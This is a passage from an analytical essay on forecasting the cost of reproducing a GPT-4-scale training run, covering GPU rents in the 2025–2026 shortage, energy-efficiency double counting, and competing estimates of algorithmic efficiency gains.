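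Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' Nvidia data, a dollar bought 9% more memory capacity each year and 8% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor. If bandwidth alone limited a training run, hardware improvements would take about nine years to halve the run's cost.

Training usually runs at a speed between that extreme and the peak on the specification sheet. But each year, chips can do about 32% more 16-bit arithmetic for every byte they fetch from memory, and utilisation will fall unless developers find ways to use the extra arithmetic. Epoch AI cites a range of 20% to 70% for utilisation in AI training, so it could move in either direction. If it fell from 35% to 25% over five years, a 30% annual gain in peak speed per dollar would shrink to about 22% in FLOP per dollar.

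Price-performance can be misleading when it leaves out the network that connects the chips. In Epoch AI's data, the best 32-bit figure in 2023 was for a cheap gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ peak FLOP per dollar over two years. That is about twice the 16-bit figure for an H100 bought at $30,000. But some cheap gaming cards are too unreliable for a large cluster or have connections that are too slow, and even the GPT-3-sized run needs about 50 chips working together.

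### Rents in the shortage of 2025–2026

Chip rents depend on current demand as well as on what chips can do for their purchase price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that this rent rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These figures are the midpoints of ranges, $1.45 to $1.95 and $2.00 to $2.70, in the price history on the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page. In April the range was $2.10 to $2.70.

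A training run that needs 100,000 H100-hours would have cost $170,000 at the October rent and $235,000 at the March rent, or 38% more. If price-performance had improved at 1.3x a year, the cost would have fallen by about 10% over those five months, to $152,000. The actual cost in March was 54% above that trend.

The trend describes improvements in new chips, while this run uses the same older chips throughout. But cheaper computation on new chips should lower rents for old ones, since customers would otherwise switch. Before the shortage, rents did fall at roughly the trend rate. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, and the midpoint then fell by about 21% a year until October 2025, equivalent to a 1.26x annual gain in FLOP per dollar. The match with 1.3x may be partly luck, because chips were already scarce in 2023 and some of the fall was a return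 from high prices.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for running AI models, especially agents that carry out long tasks, and to a shortage of memory chips. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their component costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. The memory shortage therefore affected rents both by making servers more expensive and by reducing the number that operators installed. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has good access to the market but also a financial interest in it.

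News reports also show buyers paying more for hardware. An Nvidia workstation card that cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 was later listed at $16,000 on Nvidia's US marketplace, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The market research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. CloudPe, an Indian cloud provider, expects GPU cloud prices in India to rise 15–20% over 12 to 18 months, though that is one seller's forecast.

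H100 rents rose further after the spring. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing a rise from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3 by August. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28 on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier. Ornn's figure had moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 over the preceding 30 days, so a single day's rent is a poor starting point for a forecast.

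Rents for newer chips rose even faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn data, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, showing that rents since January had risen 35% for the H100, 160% for the later H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip. A dollar therefore bought less than half as much time on a B200 as in January. Blackwell had already pushed Epoch AI's purchase-price measure sharply upwards, but that series does not capture the shortage, because it ends in 2025 and holds each chip's price constant except for the H100 and H200.

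Rents for the same chip also vary widely by seller and contract type. *Spotlight* (2026) found that an H100 at three large clouds in June 2026 averaged $10.08 an hour on demand, but $2.87 for spot capacity, which the cloud can take back at short notice. In September, *AquiLLM* (2026) found on-demand prices of $2 to $3.50 at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at large ones. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rent at $3.53. A forecaster who switches from a large cloud's list price to a specialist's could record a fall of two-thirds or more with no change in the hardware.

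Posted prices can also fail to reflect a shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives large clouds extra weight, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, while prices for one-year contracts rose 38%. Cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices. By February they had sold out, so a new customer could see a price but be unable to rent a chip.

### A higher price level or a slower trend?

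A defender of the 1.3x trend can accept all of this and reply that a shortage raises prices without changing how fast they fall in the long run. Chip designers are still improving their products, and high rents give manufacturers a reason to expand production. When supply catches up, cost per FLOP should resume falling at its old rate, from a higher starting point.

If that is right, the forecast slips only slightly. A cost 54% above the trend takes 0.62 extra halvings to offset, or about four months at the combined rate in the GPT-4 example. If hardware price-performance stopped improving, the same forecast would slip by 21 months.

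Rents fell after the 2023 shortage and may fall again. SemiAnalysis' composite index dropped from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.34 by the second quarter of 2025. But the present shortage may last longer because it includes memory, and memory per dollar was improving slowly even before prices jumped. SemiAnalysis also notes that cloud companies rush to buy more hardware when rents rise, which tightens supply further. The rise still seems more likely to be a temporary shock to the price level than a change in the long-run trend, but one year of rising rents is too little evidence to settle the question.

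Prices over the next few years could show which possibility is right. If rents fall by a factor of 1.3 a year from their October 2025 level, an H100 on a one-year rental, or the equivalent computation on a newer chip, would cost about $1.00 an hour in October 2027. A rent near $1.00 would mean the market had fully recovered. About $1.55 would fit a lasting rise in the price level, with rents still falling at the old rate from there. A rent of $2.35 or more would mean renters had seen no improvement since March 2026.

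The comparison requires prices from actual transactions with the same contract length, across several chip generations, in a period when customers can get the capacity they want. It also requires the prices buyers pay for complete servers, split into production costs and sellers' margins. Competition can lower margins once supply recovers, but more supply alone will not restore the old trend if each new generation costs more to make per FLOP delivered over its life.

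## Energy efficiency, and how it gets counted twice

AI chips do more computation per dollar each year, and also more per joule of electricity. Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its peak energy efficiency. The H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so it can do at most 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

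A cost forecast that adds energy efficiency as a third trend, alongside price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, can count the same hardware improvement twice. Suppose a new chip runs twice as fast at the same price and power. FLOP per dollar and FLOP per joule both double. A training run then needs half the chip-hours and half the electricity, so both bills halve and the total halves. A forecaster who multiplies the two gains would wrongly conclude that the total falls to a quarter.

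### How fast energy efficiency improves

In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years, or grown 55% a year, for about half a century. This trend became known as Koomey's law. When Koomey and Naffziger reexamined the data in 2016, they found that since 2000 efficiency had doubled about every 2.6 years, or grown 31% a year. One reason for the slowdown is that after about 2005, engineers could no longer shrink transistors without packing more heat into the same area. Over a decade, the older rate gives an 83-fold gain and the newer one only 14-fold.

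The energy efficiency of leading AI chips is usually estimated to grow 40% a year, doubling every two years. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and Epoch AI's overview page, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly the same rate. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a research institute for the electricity industry, the estimate is based on only nine widely used chips since 2019 and has an interval of 30% to 60%. Hobbhahn and colleagues had earlier found growth of 26% a year, with an interval of 23% to 29%, for 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. Their estimate is statistically firmer because the sample is larger, but it may understate progress in the chips that AI companies buy.

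Recent hardware doesn't settle whether 26% or 40% a year is the better estimate. Nvidia's B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 and has a rated power of 1,000 watts, which makes it about 60% more efficient. The two chips came out two years apart, so efficiency rose by about 27% a year. But Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out little more than a year earlier. EPRI averages the two estimates to get 33%. Its high scenario of 52% assumes that developers also switch to 8-bit training within five years, which would be a one-off gain.

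Data on whole clusters suggest a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months while their power requirements doubled every 13 months. Performance per watt therefore grew about 33% a year. Their hardware cost doubled every year, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 26% a year. The two rates are close partly because faster chips raise both. A figure of 1.4x a year is therefore reasonable for leading chips but somewhat high for hardware in general.

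### Electricity as part of the bill

For a developer who owns the chips, the cost of a run has two parts:

Cost = FLOP needed × (hardware cost per FLOP + electricity cost per FLOP)

Each FLOP has a hardware cost and an electricity cost. Better price-performance lowers the first, and better energy efficiency lowers the second, which also depends on the price of power and on how much power the cooling and the rest of the data centre use. Algorithmic efficiency reduces the number of FLOP needed, so it acts as a multiplier on the whole cost, whereas energy efficiency affects only the electricity part.

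How much the double counting matters depends on energy's share of the training cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the hardware and energy costs of final training runs for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. On average, 44% of the cost went on AI chips, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. When they included the cost of experiments and research staff for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, energy fell to 2–6% of the total. A forecast for the final run alone should use about 9%. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes energy costs as "small relative to hardware costs" but gives no percentage.

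With a 9% share, and with price-performance growing 1.3x a year and energy efficiency 1.4x, the cost of a fixed number of FLOP after one year is:

0.91 ÷ 1.3 + 0.09 ÷ 1.4 = 0.764 of what it was

That is a 1.31-fold improvement, against 1.3-fold for hardware prices alone. Multiplying the two trends would give 1.82.

Electricity bills may understate the role of power, because a more efficient chip also needs less cooling and electrical equipment, and Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of data-centre infrastructure beyond servers and networking. If such costs brought the power-related share to 20%, the yearly improvement would still be only 1.32-fold. Multiplying the two rates is wrong whatever the share, because the combined improvement always lies between 1.3-fold, if power costs nothing, and 1.4-fold, if power is the entire cost.

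A cloud company that rents out chips pays for their electricity and recovers the money through the rent, so a forecaster who starts from current rents and projects future ones shouldn't add an electricity term.

### What the double count does to a date

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, multiplying 1.3, 1.4 and 3 implies that costs fall 5.5x a year. Removing the 1.4, which is the double count, lowers this to 3.9x. The table applies both rates to GPT-4's starting cost of $50 million. It also shows the result of correctly treating electricity as 9% of the bill.

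| Calculation | Fall in the first year | Cost after five years | Time to reach $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price × algorithms | 3.90x | $55,000 | 61 months |
| The same, with electricity as 9% of the starting cost | 3.93x | $54,000 | 61 months |
| Price × energy × algorithms | 5.46x | $10,000 | 49 months |

After five years, the double count makes the run look 5.4 times cheaper than it is and brings forward the date when the run is forecast to cost $50,000 by a year. Adding electricity correctly moves that date by about a week, so a forecaster can leave energy efficiency out of a dollar forecast for this period with almost no loss of accuracy.

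This shortcut works because the cost of electricity falls about as fast as the cost of hardware. If chips kept getting cheaper but stopped becoming more energy-efficient, electricity would grow from 9% of the cost to 27% in five years, and the run would cost $69,000. A large rise in the price of power would have a similar effect. Over a longer period, electricity could then become most of the cost, and the forecaster would have to model it separately.

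### Eight H100s for three hours

The same proportions hold for a very small run. Renting eight H100s for three hours at $3.04 per chip-hour costs about $73. At their rated 700 watts, the chips alone would use 16.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Cottier and colleagues put the average power draw of GPUs in training at 75% of the rated figure, which reduces the total to 12.6 kWh.

The rest of the data centre needs power too. Epoch AI estimates that a whole server uses 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, that switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. Together these multiply the GPUs' energy use by 2.44, so the run uses about 31 kWh. The estimates are based largely on the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, and may differ for an H100 server.

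In Ostrovsky's data, the average US electricity price between 2000 and 2024, adjusted for inflation, was roughly $0.15 to $0.20 per kWh. At those prices the electricity costs $4.60 to $6.15, or 6% to 8% of the rental bill. Even if the chips ran at full rated power throughout, it would cost at most $8.20, or 11%. Data centres often pay less than the average customer, so the true share is probably lower.

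If energy efficiency doubled and nothing else changed, this electricity bill would halve. A cloud company that passed on the whole saving would charge about $70 instead of $73. Applying the doubling to the whole price, rather than only to the electricity, would give $36.50.

### When to forecast in energy

Energy efficiency is the right hardware trend when the forecast is in kilowatt-hours instead of dollars:

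Energy per run = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per joule

FLOP per joule here has to be measured for the whole data centre, after utilisation and overheads. An H100 at 35% utilisation and 75% of rated power, with Epoch AI's overheads, performs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each joule the data centre draws, a fifth of the peak figure. At that rate, a run of GPT-4's size, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would use about 22 million kWh. If algorithms improve 3x a year and energy efficiency 1.4x, the energy needed to reach the same target falls 4.2x a year. After five years it would be about 16,500 kWh, which an average American household uses in 19 months. Price-performance isn't part of this calculation, and energy efficiency has little effect on the one in dollars.

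Energy also matters when a developer has the money but can't get the power. EPRI's white paper forecasts the power needed for the largest training runs by dividing growth in computation by growth in both run length and energy efficiency. With computation growing 4x a year, run length 1.26x and efficiency 1.4x, power demand grows 2.27x a year. Run length matters because a longer run spreads the same energy over more time. The white paper cautions that these factors are not independent, because a company with more efficient chips may train a bigger model instead of using less power.

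Analysts disagree about how often power will be the binding limit. EPRI expects the largest training runs to grow from 100–150 megawatts in 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts by 2028, and Cottier and colleagues warn that energy's small share of cost doesn't rule out supply bottlenecks. Ostrovsky thinks that companies able to pay for the chips can probably pay for power too, and points out that xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days by installing gas turbines.

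Someone reproducing an old model on a small budget is much less likely to meet this limit. A firm with 100 kilowatts available for 90 days could power nearly 80 H100s, including their overheads, and use up to 216,000 kWh. The energy needed for the GPT-4-sized run has to fall a hundredfold to fit within that total, which takes a little over three years at 4.2x a year. Getting the cost down to $50,000 takes five years. The run has to satisfy both limits, so the budget determines the date in this case. If power shortages elsewhere make data-centre space scarce, a small developer will mostly notice through higher rents, which are already included in price-performance.

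### Model gains and chip gains in *Intelligence per Watt*

Some published measurements of energy use combine gains from better chips with gains from better models, which can cause a different mix-up. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, studied language models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. They divided each model's accuracy on chat and reasoning questions by the average power the chip drew while answering. The best pairing they tested for 2025, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max, scored 5.3 times as high as the best for 2023, Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000. *Intelligence per Watt* attributes a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better chips.

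Multiplying these two factors is valid because neither includes prices and each covers a separate part of the gain, but neither belongs in a forecast of training cost. The 3.1x is the rise in the share of questions answered successfully, from 23.2% to 71.3%. It measures how much models improved, whereas a cost forecast needs the fall in the computation required to reach a fixed target. The rise also can't continue for long, because going from 71.3% to 100% would add only another factor of 1.4.

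The 1.7x gain for chips reflects a drop in average power from about 293 watts to 171, calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt. That ignores how long each answer takes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues included time by measuring accuracy per joule, the chip gain rose to 5.9x and the total to 18x. Some of the chip gain comes from starting with an older card, since the datasheet for the one used for 2023 dates from 2019.

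All these figures come from running finished models on one question at a time. Processing 64 questions together on cloud hardware improved accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold, far more than the gain from better chips over the whole period. Training already processes data in large batches, so gains measured on single questions are a poor guide to training efficiency.

The 3.1x is also easy to misread as a yearly rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast better algorithms make models cheaper to run. They took the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score with openly released models and divided it by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. They didn't also divide by energy efficiency, which would have removed some of the hardware gain twice. But they describe their result as similar to the 3.1x in *Intelligence per Watt*,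 which accumulated over two years and amounts to about 1.8x a year. Over five years, 3.1x a year would give a 286-fold gain, while 3.1x every two years would give only a 17-fold gain.

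## Algorithmic efficiency: how it is defined and measured

The forecast in the GPT-4 example depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which is also the rate researchers know least about. They can look up a chip's specifications and price, but to find out how much computation a given year's methods need for a given result, they have to train models with those methods or infer the answer from models that others have trained. Estimates of the yearly improvement range from 1.6x to nearly 60x.

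### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the old method's computation to match the new method's results. If the old method needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for a result that the new method reaches with 10²¹, the gain is 4.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from the transformer, the network architecture introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models. They found that a transformer's loss is typically about 4.6% lower than that of an older architecture with the same parameters and data. Because loss falls slowly as computation grows, the older architectures would need about 7.2 times as much computation to make up the difference (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7).

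Forecasters need a rate, so they convert a total gain of G over y years into a yearly factor of G^(1/y). For example, a 64-fold gain over six years is equivalent to 2x a year, which means the computation needed halves every 12 months.

The measure counts FLOP, so it leaves out software that makes a chip do the same FLOP faster. FlashAttention, for example, reduces how often the chip fetches data from memory. This raises utilisation, so a forecaster who also credited the gain to algorithmic efficiency would count it twice.

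### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure progress is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the FLOP used. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classification. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured how much computation each needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the best model of 2012. By 2019, the best needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. They reported this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given an 11x improvement over the same period.

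Training computation is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, multiplied by the FLOP in each epoch. Newer models needed less of both. But part of the gain came from AlexNet's long training, because an inefficient starting model makes later progress look faster than it was. If AlexNet had been trained for 62 epochs instead of about 90, the total gain over seven years would have been 30x, and the halving time would have been nearly two months longer.

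Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises the method because the result depends on which benchmark and score the researcher picks. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more computation, so better algorithms seem to matter less. A hard score might take an early model an almost unlimited amount of computation, so algorithms seem to explain all the progress. This is a serious problem for estimating one rate for a whole field. It matters less for a cost forecast, which has a fixed target, provided the rate comes from a target of similar difficulty. AlexNet's accuracy was the frontier in 2012, as GPT-4's performance was a decade later, but classifying photographs is a very different task from writing text.

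Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model on an English–French translation test with 61 times less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain of 7.2 times for the transformer in general, so the gain from a single invention can vary widely with the test and the model it replaces.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining large language models is very expensive, and outsiders often lack the code and data. Researchers can instead collect published results and fit an equation that separates the effect of computation from that of time.

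*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applied this approach to ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. They also estimated how much each factor contributed to higher accuracy using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages what each factor adds across combinations of the others. They found that better algorithms contributed roughly as much as greater computation.

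If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI used this rate as the baseline in its Direct Approach model, with an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6x. Because progress on transformative AI might be faster or slower than in image classification, the model multiplies the baseline by a separate adjustment.

Two years later, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the method to language models. They gathered results for over 400 models and could use 231 of them. For each one they had a publication date, the number of parameters, the size of the training set and a loss on one of three standard texts. They then fitted variants of this equation:

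L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the publication date, counted in years from a reference date Y0. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Without the two exponential factors, the equation is a standard scaling law for models that all use the same methods. The exponentials shrink the errors from limited parameters and data as the years pass, even when N and D stay the same.

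The rate of progress comes from two ratios of coefficients: α_year ÷ α for parameters and β_year ÷ β for data. In the data ratio, β_year measures how fast the error shrinks with each year of progress, and β measures how fast it shrinks when D grows. Dividing one by the other converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in data. The doubling times, in years, are:

T_N = (α ÷ α_year) × ln 2

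T_D = (β ÷ β_year) × ln 2

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two gains multiply and their rates add:

1/T_algorithm = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose α and β are both 0.1 and α_year and β_year are both 0.05. Each doubling time is then 2 × ln 2 = 1.39 years, or 16.6 months, and the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.3 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits E and lets A and B differ between the three texts. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so efficiency improves 2.7x a year, and plausibly anywhere from 1.8x to 6.3x. Scharre used the 2.7x rate for GPT-4.

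In the later peer-reviewed version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues revised the estimate, reporting a halving time of 6.1 months for the preferred equation (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3 months) and 7.5 months across all versions of the equation. The abstract still gives "approximately every 8 months", but its interval is now about 2 to 22 months. Using 6.1 months instead of 8.4 makes the date in the GPT-4 example 14 months earlier, so forecasters who cite the rate need to specify the version of the paper and the equation it comes from.

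The original rate implies a total gain of about 22,000x from 2014 to 2023, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues point out that their data do not show a gain of even 10,000x. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with the enormous amount of computation needed for such a comparison. They also say that their results are not compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to perform like much larger ones. This is a reason for caution in using the rate to forecast a thousandfold fall in cost, especially since some gains may depend on the size of the training run.

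### Whitfill's correction

Later models in these data tend to have both better algorithms and more computation, which makes the two effects hard to separate and is one reason for the wide intervals. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a different problem that can bias the estimate regardless of sample size.

The fitted equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some are ahead of others, and developers choose how much computation and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose that the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data. Both advantages lower their losses, but the equation has no term for their better algorithms, so the fit attributes the whole difference in loss to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate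 of progress, β_year ÷ β, is too low. If developers with weak algorithms compensate by using more data, the estimated rate is too high instead. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data, with data efficiency set to improve by 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a developer's algorithms and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much algorithms differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

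Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that kept the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the rate is β_year ÷ β, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that they overstated it by a factor of nine. If that factor applied to the whole rate, a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years, and algorithms would improve more slowly than chips.

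That comparison probably exaggerates the error. Whitfill replaces β but keeps β_year from the original fit, although the two were estimated together. The experiments used an equation with a floor, E, while the preferred equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues has none. Losses flatten as they approach the floor. In an equation without one, this looks like a weak response to data, so β and β_year both come out small and their ratio can still be about right. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that leaving out E barely changed their halving times. Whitfill's argument therefore makes the estimate more uncertain in both directions, but it isn't a good reason to divide the rate by nine.

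### Inferring efficiency from benchmark scores

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than loss does, but each one covers only a narrow range of ability before the best models score nearly 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 published results. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

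They then related a model's capability, C, to its training computation, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that Δb is 0.297 and k is 0.168, so the computation needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

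The weak point of this estimate is k, which can only be estimated from models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The Llama 2 value of k gives an efficiency gain of 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 value gives 20x. Taken together, the intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The estimate therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company, regardless of how many benchmarks go into the capability scores.

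The 6x figure is based on the most capable models of each period. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead used the models with the highest b, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. The second estimate is arguably more relevant to a small budget, because a leading company can set a record by spending heavily on an ordinary training recipe, while an imitator with little money would choose the most efficient recipe available.

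### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

An even higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of progress that a single rate can combine. Frontier progress is how much more capability the leading developers get from a given amount of computation because their algorithms improve. Measuring it requires estimating how well an old method would have done with far more computation than anyone gave it. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. It can be observed directly, and forecasts of when a known capability becomes cheap should use it.

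Catch-up could easily be the faster of the two, since followers know the result is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, whereas MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones.

MIRI uses a simple statistical method. It takes training computation from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, spaced 5 points apart, MIRI selects the models that reached the level with less computation than any earlier model. It then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the minimum computation falls. The median across the levels is a 16x reduction per year, a halving time of about three months. An average weighted toward the levels MIRI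 trusts most is 57x per year, a halving time of about two months.

The rate varies enormously between levels. At 45 points the line falls 30,000-fold a year, and at 50 points only about twofold, though MIRI gives the 50-point level no weight because it rests on two models released five weeks apart. The 45-point line begins with xAI's Grok 3, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates needed far less computation. Grok 3 was an inefficient starting point, as AlexNet was with its extra epochs, so the steep fall doesn't mean algorithms improved that much in a week.

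A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the post's result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. MIRI's author reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and an unchanged median of 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. Many are also reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training the model to running it. The index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that almost nobody trained models for in 2023, which makes the older models look worse. And because the method always picks the lowest computation on record, estimates that are too low will tend to set the trend.

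The most useful level for the GPT-4 example is 20 points. GPT-4 scored 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass that level. Between March 2023 and July 2025, seven later models each further lowered the computation needed to reach it, and the fitted line falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. This is well below MIRI's headline figures but more than three times Scharre's factor of 2.7 a year. The comparison is loose because an average of ten benchmarks is a different target from a loss. The objections about benchmark training and reasoning models also apply here.

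The choice of models matters just as much in smaller comparisons. As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, performed better and needed about a tenth of the training computation, which would be an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* uses the same Qwen family but compares models with similar training computation. Its data points range from about 1x to 10x a year, with a best guess of 4x.

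MIRI also took earlier studies into account and expected 20x catch-up progress over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Anson Ho, lead author on two of the studies above, gave a lower estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he says these numbers might change from day to day.

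*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't measure the same thing. The first is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' result for pre-training. The second is a guess of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The third, from Gundlach and colleagues, is for the price of running models.

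### How much of the progress is better data?

All these studies count gains from better training data as part of algorithmic efficiency. If a new model reaches an old score with less computation, the result alone doesn't show whether the gain came from a better network or better text. In early 2026, Ho wrote that most of the measured progress might come from data. He pointed out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet progress of 10x a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient.

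Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, made the argument earlier, mainly from experience in the field. He says Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, because its developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from.

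Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training data with those from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, was selected by a trained filter from a much larger part of the web. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12x, compared with 3.7x for recipes.

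Multiplying these two figures gives 44x, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, they found that efficiency had improved by 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. A forecaster who entered data and recipes as separate trends would therefore overstate the fall in cost about threefold. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but gains that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply in computation.

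The main reason to doubt that data matter this much at the frontier is that GPT-4's training run was about two million times larger than the experiment. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, since these have little room for useless text. Large models have capacity to spare, and a developer who filters too strictly runs short of text and has to repeat it. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't detect that benefit.

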